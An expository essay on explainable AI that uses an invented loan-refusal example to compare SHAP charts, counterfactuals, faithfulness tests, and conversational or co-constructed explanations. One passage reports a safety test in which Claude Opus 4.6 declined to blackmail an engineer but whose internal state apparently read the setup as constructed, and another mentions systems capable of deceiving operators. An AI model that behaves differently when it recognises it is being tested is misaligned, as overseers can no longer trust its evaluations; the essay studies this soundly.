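# Explanation as interaction: modelling the user's understanding in explainable AI

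## What it means to explain an AI system to someone

Explainable AI (XAI) is the branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to make the predictions and decisions of machine-learning systems understandable to people. It deals mostly with systems whose computations are too complex for people to follow, such as a neural network or a hundred decision trees voting together. Researchers have therefore built methods that produce something simpler alongside the output, such as a chart, a rule or a sentence, which they call an explanation.

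An explanation involves an explainer, which may be a person or a piece of software, and an explainee, who receives it. *Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-based XAI Systems* (Mindlin, Robrecht and colleagues, 2024) describes the explanations that most methods in the field produce as one-shot and one-way. The software produces a chart, for example, and the explainee has to interpret it without further help. *Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations* (Buschmeier, Buhl and colleagues, 2023) treats the explainee's understanding as the goal of explaining. By that standard, even a correct chart fails as an explanation if it leaves the explainee with a false belief.

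### A refused loan

Suppose a person applies to a bank for a loan. The bank's model estimates the applicant's risk of default at 68%, and the bank refuses anyone above 50%. The refusal comes with a chart of the features (the facts about the applicant that the model takes as input) that most affected the estimate. The chart starts from the average risk across all applicants, 32%, and shows how far each feature moved the estimate. Late payments added 20 percentage points, five open loans added 16, a short time in the present job added 4, and the applicant's income subtracted 4.

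These figures are invented, but the layout follows a real study. In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) asked volunteers to act as private lenders and showed them loan requests in which every feature raised or lowered the default risk from an average of 32%.

Charts of this kind often come from SHAP, a method built on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. Here the players are the features, and the winnings are the 36 points between the average applicant and this one. Suppose that the job and the income have the same effect whatever the other features are, so that only late payments and open loans need working out. If we fix the applicant's five open loans and draw everything else from other applicants, the model's average estimate rises from 32% to 40%. If we fix the late payments instead, it rises to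 44%. If we fix both, it rises to 68%, well above the 52% that the two effects would give if they simply added up, because this model rates the combination as especially risky. The open loans therefore add 8 points if they are fixed first, but 24 if they are fixed after the late payments. SHAP gives them the average, 16 points. With more features, it averages over every possible order.

So the applicant can correctly conclude that late payments moved this estimate more than open loans did, and that income helped. The chart does not show what the applicant should change, what the model would predict after a change, or how it treats anyone else. For example, five open loans would add fewer points for someone with a clean payment record.

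People sometimes draw conclusions that an explanation doesn't support. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people without training in machine learning about a model that scored applications for a higher credit-card limit. All nine could read the ranking of the features and the direction of each contribution from a SHAP chart. But four also took the size and sign of a contribution as a guide to what would happen if the feature changed. One reasoned that three features had pulled the score down, so their values must be low and the applicant should raise them. In an online follow-up, 54 people saw only the SHAP chart and a short note on what it conveyed. They answered 67.6% of questions correctly when the chart contained the answer, but 28.7% when it did not and the right response was "cannot tell from this explanation".

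Specialists run similar risks. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, a 2026 paper, describes a doctor who sees one patient's SHAP value for age. The doctor may naturally assume that patients of a similar age have similar values. Or, after plotting many patients and seeing the values rise with age, the doctor may assume that the prediction rises with age too. Either assumption can be wrong, because the contribution of age can depend on other features, such as whether exercise brings on chest pain.

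### Other kinds of explanation

The refused applicant may well care less about the ranking than about getting the loan, and other methods serve that purpose better. A what-if query changes one feature, leaves the rest alone and reports the new prediction. Running the query for each possible number of open loans might give this:

| Open loans | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (now) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
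| Predicted risk | 54% | 41% | 38% | 46% | 58% | 68% |

Someone who read the chart as "open loans are bad" and closed all five would be refused again, at 54%, because this model also gives a worse score to people with no current borrowing. Plotting the row of figures as a line gives an individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve. A partial dependence plot averages these curves over all applicants, so it shows the model's general tendency but can be far off for any one person. At five open loans, the average curve would be at 40%, the figure from the SHAP calculation, while this applicant's curve is at 68%.

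A counterfactual explanation names a small change that would have produced a different outcome. Here it would be: "The bank would have approved you if you had three open loans instead of five." This is the most practical of the explanations so far, but it can also mislead, because it mentions only open loans, although late payments contributed more to the refusal. Seven of the nine people Xuan and colleagues interviewed assumed that the features in a counterfactual were the most important ones. All nine tried to judge importance from the slope or shape of the ICE curve, and assumed that one applicant's curve would hold for others.

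The methods are only partly responsible for these problems. Each answers one question accurately enough, but misunderstandings arise when the explainee has a different question in mind and the explanation doesn't indicate which one it answers.

### Beliefs on both sides

The applicant forms a mental model from the chart, an internal picture of how the system works that a person uses to predict what it will do. People form one whether or not anyone helps them, and every encounter with the system adjusts it. The applicant who believes that fewer loans always mean less risk has a mental model that predicts correctly from five loans down to two, but incorrectly below two.

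The explainer may also have a picture of the person receiving the explanation. A loan officer talking to an applicant will soon form a view of what the applicant already knows, wants and has misunderstood. In software, the counterpart is a user model. Buschmeier and colleagues use the term "partner model" for an explainer's representation of the other party, and point out that its assumptions about what the explainee knows can be wrong. An officer might wrongly assume the applicant knows that paying off a loan early closes it, and base the whole explanation on that assumption. A fixed explanation, which the explainer produces once and doesn't change whatever the recipient does next, needs no user model, though its designer will have had some typical reader in mind.

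A mental model can also be wrong because the explanation was false. Faithfulness, which some authors call fidelity, is the degree to which an explanation reflects what actually produced the output. Persuasiveness is its power to convince. Suppose the bank had written, "We refused you because your income is too low." Many applicants would find this persuasive, since banks do care about income, but it would be unfaithful, because in this case income lowered the predicted risk. Chromik and Butz, in *Human-XAI Interaction*, list transparency and persuasiveness among seven goals that an explanation may serve, and warn that the goals can conflict.

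Sarkar (2024) argues that a language model's explanation of its own output is not really an explanation, because it does not accurately reflect the process that produced the output. Numerical explanations can also mislead. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) gives a lending example in which grouping ages into bands before running SHAP makes age appear less important for one applicant, although the classifier is unchanged. A lender that did not want to draw attention to age could publish the banded version without changing its model.

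### Feeling that one understands, and passing a test

Asking people whether they understood an explanation is the easiest way to find out if it worked, but their answers are often unreliable. In the lending study by Chromik and colleagues, 107 online participants rated their own understanding on a seven-point scale. Their average rating was 4.33 after they saw only the model's predictions and 4.75 after they explored the SHAP values. They then answered an average of 2.66 out of eight prediction questions correctly, compared with the 1.86 expected from guessing. Once they had seen their results, their average rating fell to 3.64, lower than before they had received any explanation. Psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth, in which people overestimate how well they understand how something works until they have to use the knowledge.

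People can also learn more from an explanation they find less understandable. In *Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI* (2021), participants found an explanation of the algorithm's general workings more understandable than Shapley values, but the Shapley values led to higher scores on the comprehension test. Mistakenly believing that one understands a system can lead to over-reliance, which means following its advice even when it is wrong. *Features of Explainability* (2022) describes an experiment with a simulated blood-sugar app in which people who received rules contrasting one recommendation with another reported better understanding but were no better at predicting the app's behaviour. They also tended to over-rely on its advice.

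Many experimenters prefer to test understanding with forward simulation, in which people predict the system's output on cases they have not studied. For example, a participant might predict whether a bank's model would approve or refuse each of ten new loan applications. If the participant gets seven right using common sense about late payers, then eight right on the same ten after an explanation, the gain is only one. Another participant who goes from four to eight has gained four. Recording only the final scores would hide this difference.

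In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) took their baseline after participants had seen the model's predictions but no explanations. Participants studied 16 examples with the model's predictions, then predicted its output on 16 or 32 new inputs. Next, they studied the same 16 examples with explanations added and made predictions for the same new inputs again. The later gain therefore excludes what they could learn from the model's predictions on a first reading, though it may include some benefit from seeing the examples twice. Mindlin and colleagues took their baseline before participants had seen any predictions, so it measures only intuition. To isolate the effect of format, they compared two groups who received the same kinds of explanation in different forms.

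A similar test can be used for language models. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), a predictor sees a model's answer to one question and predicts the model's answer to an altered question about the same text, first without the model's explanation and then with it. The test measures counterfactual simulatability, which is how well an explanation of one output helps an observer predict the outputs on altered inputs.

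Passing a forward simulation test shows one form of understanding but may not show another. Buschmeier and colleagues separate comprehension, or "knowing that", from enabledness, or "knowing how". An applicant who can state that the model weighs open loans and late payments together has some comprehension, while one who can work out which changes would turn the refusal into an approval, and make them, is enabled. Both range from shallow to deep, and each usually helps develop the other. Forward simulation mainly measures enabledness, and a person can do fairly well on it with a rule of thumb and little idea of why the rule works.

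*The explanation dialogues*, a 2025 study of what experts require of explanations under the European Union's data-protection law, records the view that customers who receive a SHAP chart could contest a decision without understanding the explanation, because they would know where to inquire further. That may be enough if the purpose of explaining is to let people challenge a bank, but auditing the model would take much more.

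### Three things called interactive

Conversation with a machine about its reasoning is an old idea. The explaining programs of the 1970s and 1980s were designed to put their internal goals and strategies into words (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019, *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*). When the medical program MYCIN asked a question, a doctor could type "why" and read the rule it was working through (Stumpf, *Explainable AI*, reproduces such an exchange). An explanation is interactive, in the broadest sense, if its later content depends on what the recipient says or does. This definition covers three quite different arrangements.

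In the simplest kind of interactive explanation, the user chooses what to see. The bank's website lets the refused applicant choose from a menu of questions, such as which features counted most, what would reverse the decision, and what would happen with three open loans. Labarta, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *X-SYS*, define interactive explanation this way, requiring only that the user's actions can change which model or explanation the system shows, compares or tests. MYCIN's "why" is also of this kind. Two applicants with the same file who click on the same items get the same answers, even if they misunderstand different things.

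A system that adapts to the user also needs a user model. When the applicant asks how much more income they would need to be approved, the system infers that they wrongly believe income counted against their application. It corrects that belief before answering the question. It might also skip explaining default risk to someone who works in a bank.

In the most demanding arrangement, which researchers call co-construction, both sides can revise what they are explaining. The applicant says that they cannot close two loans this year and that a smaller loan would be enough. The topic then shifts from why the bank refused the original request to which request it would accept, a topic neither party had set at the start.

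The research literature sometimes mixes up these labels. Mindlin and colleagues present dialogue-based explanation as a co-constructive process that adapts to the individual. In their experiment, however, participants in the interactive group chose from a panel of preset questions and received preset types of answer. The system kept no record of what each person believed. The results are therefore evidence about letting users choose their questions, and any benefit of adapting explanations to each user needs separate evidence.

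## The case for explanations that stay fixed

The bank's chart stays the same whatever the refused applicant does with it. That is a drawback if the applicant misreads it, but a fixed explanation also has advantages that a conversation lacks. People can pass it around and argue about it. Researchers can reproduce it and compare it with others under controlled conditions, software can score it without human participants, and its designers can aim to leave nothing out. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges these advantages, even though it argues that language models should explain themselves in dialogue.

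Kim and colleagues use the term inspective interpretability for research that opens up a model and studies it without the model's active help. It usually produces an artefact, such as highlighted pixels in an image, a list of influential training examples or a diagram of a mechanism inside the network.

### Sharing and repeating an explanation

Suppose the applicant takes the chart to a consumer adviser, who doubts that five open loans really added 16 points. The adviser can send the chart to a statistician, who can recompute the figure if the bank gives access to the model, and the bank's analysts can dispute the result. They are all discussing the same numbers. If the applicant had questioned a chatbot instead, the adviser would have a transcript shaped by one person's questions. Kim and colleagues accept that artefacts help people to criticise a finding and reach consensus, because everyone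 experiences them in much the same way.

That last point is too generous. Xuan and colleagues found that some readers of a SHAP chart draw unsupported conclusions that others avoid. In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) cite evidence that even trained professionals misread SHAP and similar tools. A group can agree on the figures in a correct chart and still all misunderstand what they mean.

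Kim and colleagues also suggest that the model write a summary at the end of a conversation, like the notes of a meeting, so that the user has something to share. The applicant might leave with a page stating that the bank would have approved someone with three open loans, and the adviser could test that by running the model. But the summary restores only part of what was lost, because it covers what this applicant happened to discuss, at a level that suits this applicant. The adviser receives a fixed explanation written for somebody else. Even an accurate summary of the conversation may be wrong about the bank's model.

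A summary doesn't make the conversation repeatable either. Two teams that run SHAP on the same application with the same settings should get the same chart. They can then change one thing, such as the layout, and see whether readers do better. In a conversation, each participant's replies change what the explainer produces next, and a language model's wording also varies. Kim and colleagues say this makes it exceptionally difficult to run controlled comparisons or isolate the effect of one variable. Researchers can still randomly assign people to a conversation or a chart and compare average test scores, but they will find it harder to tell which part of the conversation made the difference.

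### Why convincing people is a poor test

The easiest way to compare explanations is to measure whether people find them convincing. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that such judgements have no place in a test of faithfulness. People who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's reasoning would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. They can instead judge its plausibility, which is how convincing it seems. Someone could notice that the model approves poorer people and conclude that the sentence blaming low income for the refusal is false, but their evidence would be the model's behaviour, not how the sentence sounds.

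Better decisions don't prove that an explanation is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would learn to trust answers that came with highlighted words, and their decisions would improve, but the highlights would misrepresent how the system reached its answers. This might not matter to someone who only wants to know when to trust the system, but it would matter a great deal to a judge who relied on such an explanation of a prediction that a defendant would reoffend.

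Real explanations can also convince people when the prediction is wrong. In *HIVE* (2021), a study of explanations for image classifiers, participants found 60% of the explanations for incorrect predictions convincing. This shows that a convincing explanation is weak evidence of a correct prediction. The figure does not measure unfaithfulness, because some of those explanations may have been faithful accounts of a mistake.

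The problem gets worse when researchers use people's reactions to decide which methods to develop. Herman (2017), in *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability*, points out that people understand and trust explanations more when they match their expectations. If those expectations are wrong, an explanation can score well in human evaluation because it agrees with the error. Journals then publish the methods that score best, other researchers imitate them, and the field moves towards persuasive explanations without anyone intending it. A combined score for faithfulness and plausibility would hide this change, since a gain in plausibility could offset a loss in faithfulness. *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (2022) argues that the two can be independent and that no single score can capture both.

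These arguments rule out people's opinions as a test of faithfulness, but they still allow tests that involve people in other ways. Jacovi and Goldberg list forward simulation among the existing tests, since it checks people's predictions of the model's output against its actual output.

### Scoring without people

Other tests need no participants at all. An erasure test removes the features that an explanation ranks highest and measures how much the prediction changes, or keeps only those features and measures how much of the prediction survives. In the loan example, "removing" a feature can mean replacing this applicant's value with values from other applicants and averaging the results:

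| What the model receives from this applicant | Predicted risk |
|---|---|
| Everything | 68% |
| Everything except late payments and open loans | 32% |
| Only late payments and open loans | 68% |
| Everything except income | 72% |
| Only income | 28% |

The chart passes because its two top features account for the whole rise above the 32% average. The sentence about low income fails because removing low income raises the risk, when it should have reduced it if low income had caused the refusal.

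Researchers can run such tests thousands of times, adjusting a method after each run. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017) calls this functionally grounded evaluation and notes that it avoids experiments with people, which take time, money and ethical approval even when they are simple. With language models, researchers can also test explanations in words this way. The research group EleutherAI, for instance, gives a language model the description of a feature (here, a pattern of activity inside a network), asks it to write passages that match the description, and counts how many of them activate the feature.

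Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, go further and train the explainer on an automatic score. They take an activation, a list of numbers recording a language model's internal state at one point in a text. One copy of the model describes the activation in English, and another tries to recover the numbers from the description alone. The score is the fraction of variance explained:

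1 − (average squared error of the recovered numbers ÷ average squared error of always guessing the mean activation)

A score of 0 means recovery is no better than guessing the mean, and 1 means it is perfect. Scores began at about 0.3 to 0.4 and reached 0.6 to 0.8. The descriptions also became more informative on separate tests, though sometimes only slightly. On one classification test, accuracy rose from 83% to 86%.

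But the descriptions still made many false claims about the text, and they became less well written. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the score cannot establish truth, because a description can identify something while being wrong about it. Neighbours may direct a visitor to "the doctor's house" years after the doctor moved out, and the visitor will still find it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did find that deleting true claims damaged recovery more than deleting false ones, so the score is somewhat related to truth, but the effect was too noisy to check individual claims reliably.

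They also found that paraphrasing a description or translating it into French lowered the score only slightly, but cutting it to two or three sentences lowered it substantially. A summary of a conversation may lose detail in the same way.

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* recommends automatic scoring mainly for kinds of explanation that experiments with people have already validated, so the method still depends partly on people. It is also unclear which automatic test to trust. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), existing tests of faithfulness rest on different assumptions, and their conclusions can vary across tasks and models.

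### Leaving nothing out

A conversation covers only what the user asks about and what the explainer chooses to mention. Suppose the bank's model also penalises anyone who has moved house twice in a year. An applicant who has not moved has no reason to ask about this, and it will not appear in a summary of the conversation. Such an omission might conceal unfair treatment of other people or, in a system capable of deceiving its operators, dangerous behaviour. Kim and colleagues therefore think inspective methods may suit safety-critical work better than agentic interpretability, their own conversational proposal.

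The most ambitious of these methods belong to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out how a network computes its outputs by studying its internal components. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that a network that handles new cases well already contains an implicit explanation of its own behaviour, which researchers can extract. On this view, an explanation is right or wrong before anyone reads it. They require an explanation to refer to real parts of the network, make claims that an experiment could refute, and trace an unbroken causal chain from input to output. The companion paper *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) turns such requirements into a grading scheme that ranks an end-to-end causal account above an account of one part.

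Ayonrinde and Jaburi also require a faithful explanation to do more than match the model's outputs. One program might add the whole numbers from 1 to 100 one at a time, while another multiplies 100 by 101 and halves the result. Both give 5,050, and a description of the first would correctly predict the second's output for any other upper limit, but it would be wrong about how the second program works. For Ayonrinde and Jaburi, a faithful explanation must reproduce the intermediate steps. Over a stated range of inputs, the values it gives for each layer of the network must closely match the network's actual activations.

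Researchers can test claims about a model's intermediate steps by altering those steps. Šekrst and Geld describe an experiment in which the language model Claude Haiku 3.5 had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. A diagram of the model's internal features suggested that it represented "Texas" before answering "Austin". When the experimenters replaced the Texas feature with a California feature, the model answered "Sacramento". If the diagram had been wrong, the answer would probably not have changed in that way.

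This is strong evidence about one prompt, but it is far from a complete account. The diagram took a lot of human work and came from a substitute network that imitates the original. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that interpretability claims should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive, and find that many fall short. The same intervention may work on one input and fail on a similar one. Researchers using chat-formatted text found a feature that seemed to control refusals, but it did not carry over to ordinary web text. Writing an explanation down in a fixed form makes it possible to discover such failures, but doesn't prevent them.

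An explanation also has to leave out some detail, because the most precise account possible would include a lot of noise. Choosing what to leave out requires some idea of the reader. Ayonrinde and Jaburi concede that the best explanation depends on the concepts its reader already has and on what the reader wants to do with it.

Herman proposes first producing the most faithful explanation available, then adapting it to the user. A researcher might build a decision tree 40 levels deep and cut it to 10 for a human reader. The cut can introduce errors, but the researcher can measure them against the full tree. An interactive explainer could work from a full version in the same way.

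### Verifying the system instead

Afroogh and colleagues propose that we stop giving end users after-the-fact explanations of complex models. Instead, experts would test a system's outputs against established knowledge and real outcomes, certify its performance and keep auditing it. Users would rely on the certificate as patients rely on a prescription. Doctors have used acetaminophen (paracetamol) safely for decades, for example, although nobody fully understands how it works. For the bank, certification might mean comparing thousands of past predictions with actual defaults and checking whether the model treats any groups unfairly.

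They argue, in part, that explanations often fail to protect people from bad advice. They cite a study of 457 clinicians in which a biased model with explanations reduced diagnostic accuracy by 9.1 percentage points, and the explanations did not help the clinicians recognise the bias.

They also offer a logical argument against explaining one model with a simpler one. If the simpler model matches the original completely, the original was already understandable and the simpler one is superfluous. If it does not match, a third model must explain the gap, then a fourth, and so on forever. Neither half of the argument is persuasive. A faithful explanation may be what makes an opaque model understandable, in which case it is not superfluous. An imperfect explanation needs an estimate of its error, not a further explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg expect every explanation to be an approximation, and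 ask researchers to establish how faithful it is for particular tasks and inputs.

The case for verification is stronger as an argument about what to do first. A bank that has to choose between testing its model thoroughly and attaching charts to its refusals should test the model. But testing covers only the cases the testers think of. Lee and colleagues also note that two models can behave identically while one relies on sound reasoning and the other on a brittle shortcut.

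A system may also behave differently when it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined a safety test that gave the language model Claude Opus 4.6 an opportunity to blackmail an engineer. The model declined and never mentioned a test in its written reasoning, but the description of its internal state included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". Šekrst and Geld object that the state might reflect only that the prompt looks artificial, not a belief that the model is being tested. Either way, good behaviour in the test is weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

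Afroogh and colleagues still see a use for studying a model's internals, as work for developers and researchers. For software agents that act over many steps, they recommend tamper-resistant records of what each agent did. In *Interpreting Agentic Systems*, Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) also worry that methods designed for single predictions do not suit such agents, but they want developers to build interpretability into them from the start.

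Afroogh and colleagues acknowledge that certification has drawbacks: experts have biases, reviews cause delays, and powerful interests may capture the certifiers. A certificate could also show only that the bank's model is usually right. The refused applicant could not learn from it whether the model had gone wrong in this case, or how many loans to close before applying again.

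## The case for explanation as a conversation

A loan officer can tell a refused applicant things that a certificate can't include. A good officer would first find out what the applicant wanted to know, then answer that question and leave out most of the rest. Some philosophers, psychologists and linguists regard this exchange as the explanation itself, not just a way of delivering one. Miller (2018) reviewed their work for AI researchers in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*. Miller thought most of these researchers were relying on their own intuitions about what makes an explanation good. This is a problem because people who understand a model well are badly placed to judge what will help someone who doesn't.

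### Finding a cause and telling someone about it

The psychologist Denis Hilton argued in 1990 that explaining has two stages. The explainer first works out why something happened, then tells someone in order to close a gap in that person's knowledge. As Hilton put it, "Someone explains something to someone." The bank's SHAP chart completes only the first stage, because it isn't tailored to what the reader wants to know.

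For the second stage, Hilton borrowed the rules of cooperative conversation that the philosopher Paul Grice had set out. Grice called them maxims:

- Quality: say only what you believe and have evidence for.
- Quantity: say as much as the listener needs, and no more.
- Relation: be relevant.
- Manner: be clear, brief and orderly.

The bank's false sentence about low income would break the maxim of quality. A list of every feature in the model would break the maxim of quantity, even if all the figures were right.

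Listeners rely on speakers to follow these rules. Miller describes experiments by Tetlock and colleagues in which people predicted a student's grades after reading that he studied either 3 or 31 hours a week. When the researchers added irrelevant details about him, the predictions became less extreme in both cases. The effect disappeared when participants learned that the details had been chosen at random. They had apparently assumed that anyone who mentions a fact has a reason to. The same assumption may explain why most of the people Xuan and colleagues interviewed thought that the features in a counterfactual must be the most important ones.

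The relevance of an answer depends on the question. Miller's review found that when people ask why something happened, they are usually asking why it happened instead of something else, which Miller calls the foil. Hilton (1991), in *A conversational model of causal explanation*, gives the example of asking why the United States dropped the atom bomb on Japan in 1945 but not on North Korea in 1951. A relevant answer is that Japan had no allies who could retaliate with nuclear weapons. That answer would be little use to someone who wanted to know why the United States bombed Japan instead of invading it.

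People also select which of an event's countless possible causes to mention. They usually give one or two, favouring unusual ones that the listener doesn't know about. In an experiment by Slugoski and colleagues, which Miller describes, participants read a police report about George, who had assaulted someone in a school fight. They then explained the assault to a person who supposedly knew about George, or about the circumstances of the fight, or about neither. Participants changed their explanations to supply what the listener lacked. This doesn't seem to require special social skill. In *Attribution in conversational context*, people who pay close attention to how they come across were no more likely than others to tailor their explanations.

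Miller adds that people find causes more satisfying than probabilities. An applicant who hears that most people with a similar record default will still want to know why. Explanations are also social, because the explainer chooses what to say based on what the explainee seems to believe.

In *Explaining Explanations in AI*, Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019) argue that most explainable AI produces a simplified model of the original model. They compare it to a do-it-yourself kit for building explanations. Experts who know where the simplification breaks down can use it to answer many of their own questions, and may learn more from it than from an explanation of one decision. Applicants also have to build the explanation themselves, but they don't know where the simplification breaks down.

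Most of these findings don't require a conversation. The bank could write a letter that compared the applicant with a typical successful one, named two causes and left out the probabilities. Miller similarly proposes that a system for diagnosing glaucoma could compare each patient with stereotypical people who don't have the disease. But the applicant may have a different comparison in mind, or already know the two causes, and the bank won't find that out unless the applicant can reply.

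### Repairing a failure of understanding

The philosopher Douglas Walton (2004), in *A new dialectical theory of explanation*, defines a successful explanation as a transfer of understanding in a dialogue. One party asks a why-question about something they don't understand, and the other gives an answer that makes them understand it. A true answer that leaves the questioner as puzzled as before is not a successful explanation.

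Walton (2011), in *A dialogue system specification for explanation*, turned this definition into rules for which moves each party may make, when they may make them and what must follow. The dialogue has an opening, an explanation stage and a closing stage. The closing is the difficult part, because an explainee who says "I see" may be wrong. Walton therefore has the dialogue switch to an examination, in which the explainer questions the explainee. As Miller notes, the questions must be new, since people can repeat what they have just heard without understanding it. The examination is a small forward simulation test inside the conversation. Walton also allows the parties to stop for practical reasons, so that an explainee can't prolong the dialogue forever by asking for more.

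Sometimes the explainee rejects the explanation. Antaki and Leudar, whose work Miller also reviews, found that most statements in everyday explanations support a claim rather than name a cause. "The water is hot because the central heating is on" explains the heat to someone who has felt the water, but it is an argument that the water is hot for someone who doubts it. An applicant who believes they have never paid late needs to see the payment records before they will care how the model treats late payments, and a chart cannot switch from explaining the decision to providing that evidence.

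By the early 1990s, researchers had built programs that could do some of this. Alison Cawsey's EDGE explained complex principles to learners, planning the conversation a step at a time. If the user interrupted, it responded and then returned to its plan. Its user model recorded what the user knew and how expert they were. EDGE built this model by asking direct questions ("Do you know X?"), noting requests for clarification, and inferring the rest.

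Moore and Paris built an advisory system that recorded the effect each statement was meant to have on the user's mind. If the user didn't follow, the system could use this record to recover. A program that fills in a fixed template has no record of why each sentence is there, so it can't identify what failed.

These programs showed that software could hold such a conversation, but not that the conversation helped. Miller reports that Cawsey's evaluation was anecdotal, with a few users and no comparison with another method. The programs mostly taught or advised people and did not explain their own decisions. Miller suspects that interest faded because researchers turned to neural networks, which they had to simplify before they could explain anything.

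### Deciding together what to explain

A customer does not always arrive with a clear question. The co-construction framework, which a group of linguists, psychologists and computer scientists proposed in 2021, starts from this difficulty. Its proponents identify three limitations in earlier work on explainable AI:

- It treats an explanation as complete once it describes the system accurately, which leaves the explainee with nothing to do but receive it.
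- When it does adapt to people, it usually adapts to traits such as expertise that it has established beforehand. It ignores how a person's understanding changes during the explanation.
- It assumes that the gap in the person's knowledge exists, and that someone can identify it, before the conversation starts. In everyday life, people often discover what they don't understand while someone is explaining something else.

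In the framework, the explainer works with two quantities that change over time. The goal, G(t), is what the explainer thinks at time t that the explainee should understand. M(t) is the explainer's estimate of what the explainee understands at that moment. The explainer can't observe understanding directly and has to infer it from the explainee's words, expressions and actions. Monitoring means updating M(t) and comparing it with G(t), and scaffolding means choosing help that reduces the difference.

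The term scaffolding comes from research on how adults help children with tasks. The adult gives just enough support for the child to manage something slightly too hard to do alone, then withdraws it as the child improves. In the framework, the explainee can also scaffold the explainer by supplying information the explainer needs.

Suppose the refused applicant asks a loan officer why. The officer asks what the applicant had expected. The applicant replies that their sister also has five open loans and earns less, but was approved. The applicant now wants to know why the two of them were treated differently, so the officer drops a prepared account of default risk and asks whether the sister pays on time. The applicant says she always has. The officer explains that five loans add much less risk for someone with a clean payment record.

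To monitor the applicant's understanding, the officer asks what they will do before applying again. The applicant says they will close all five loans. The officer now knows that the applicant believes fewer loans always mean less risk. The officer scaffolds instead of just correcting this belief, showing the predicted risk with three loans (46%), two loans (38%) and none (54%), and asking which would fall below the bank's limit of 50%. The applicant works out that closing two or three loans would be enough, but closing all five would lead to another refusal.

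The applicant says that they can afford to close only one loan this year. That would leave the risk at 58%, so they ask to talk about the late payments instead. The officer had not planned to explain how the model treats old late payments, but this becomes the new topic. Before the conversation ends, the officer tries a new case and asks whether closing two loans would still be enough if the applicant missed another payment. The applicant answers that it might not be, because late payments make the open loans count for more. They had to work this out from the comparison with their sister.

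The plan to close all five loans changed the officer's estimate, M(t), and the news that only one was affordable changed the goal, G(t). A good enough user model could handle the first change, but the second requires co-construction.

The framework also covers the setting. People already know roughly how an explanation goes: the parties establish that a topic matters, settle what needs explaining, explain it, close the subject and move on. People also know their roles. An applicant may expect a bank officer to lead the conversation and may feel some pressure to show they have understood.

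So far, this is more a vocabulary than a design. A programmer would need answers to three questions that its proponents list as open: which signals reveal understanding, how an explainer works out the difference between M(t) and G(t), and how the explainer should respond to that difference. Model reconciliation, which computes an explanation from the differences between two explicit models, answers some of these questions for planning systems.

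### How much understanding is enough?

*Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior* (Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues, 2022) offers a criterion for success that doesn't require the explainer to set a goal. An explanation succeeds when the explainee's mental model is coherent, meaning that further observations of the system's behaviour don't contradict it. If an observation does contradict it, the explainee revises the mental model and checks it again. This whole process counts as the explanation, so a contradiction along the way isn't a failure.

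Jacovi and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that crashes into a wall. Debris on the camera made the software misread a 20 km/h sign as 50 km/h, and at that speed a hidden bump threw the car off the road. Someone who hears only that the car misread the sign may fill in the cause themselves and decide that the software can't read speed signs. That person could test this by asking what the car would have done with a clean camera. Jacovi and colleagues recommend interaction because it lets people look for contradictions of this kind.

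Their definition deliberately leaves out correctness. They argue that an explanation probably can't be both completely faithful and readable by people, and that people accept each other's explanations without any guarantee of truth. Two of them, Jacovi and Goldberg, had argued two years earlier that convincing people is no evidence of faithfulness. The two positions are compatible because they test coherence by how the system behaves, not by how the explainee feels about the explanation.

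The criterion is only as strict as the search for contradictions, and Jacovi and colleagues leave it to society or regulators to decide how much searching is enough. Suppose the applicant still believes that fewer loans always mean less risk, and checks the model's predictions for four, three and two loans. The risk falls from 68% to 58%, 46% and 38%, so nothing contradicts the belief. Checking the prediction for one loan would refute it, because the risk rises to 41%. An explainer who chose which cases to show could easily stop at two loans and leave the applicant with the false belief.

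Even an unlimited search would miss some misunderstandings. Someone who confused Ayonrinde and Jaburi's two adding programs would still have a perfectly coherent mental model, but could not use it to find a fault in either program. Coherence therefore suits the applicant better than it suits the bank's engineers.

### What people do when they explain

Wachsmuth and Alshomary (2022), in *Mama Always Had a Way of Explaining Things So I Could Understand*, studied real explanations with the co-construction framework in mind. They used a video series by the magazine *Wired* in which an expert explains a topic, such as black holes or blockchain, to a child, a teenager, an undergraduate, a graduate student and a fellow expert in turn. Five annotators labelled the main move in each of 1,550 turns, from 65 conversations on 13 topics:

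| Move | Share of explainers' turns | Share of explainees' turns |
|---|---|---|
| Explain something | 51.8% | 35.5% |
| Test what the other already knows | 14.1% | 0.1% |
| Test whether the other has understood | 7.1% | 0.0% |
| Ask for an explanation | 5.9% | 12.5% |
| Give feedback | 7.7% | 29.5% |
| Signal understanding | 4.7% | 13.7% |
| Signal a lack of understanding | 0.1% | 2.1% |
| Other | 8.7% | 6.6% |

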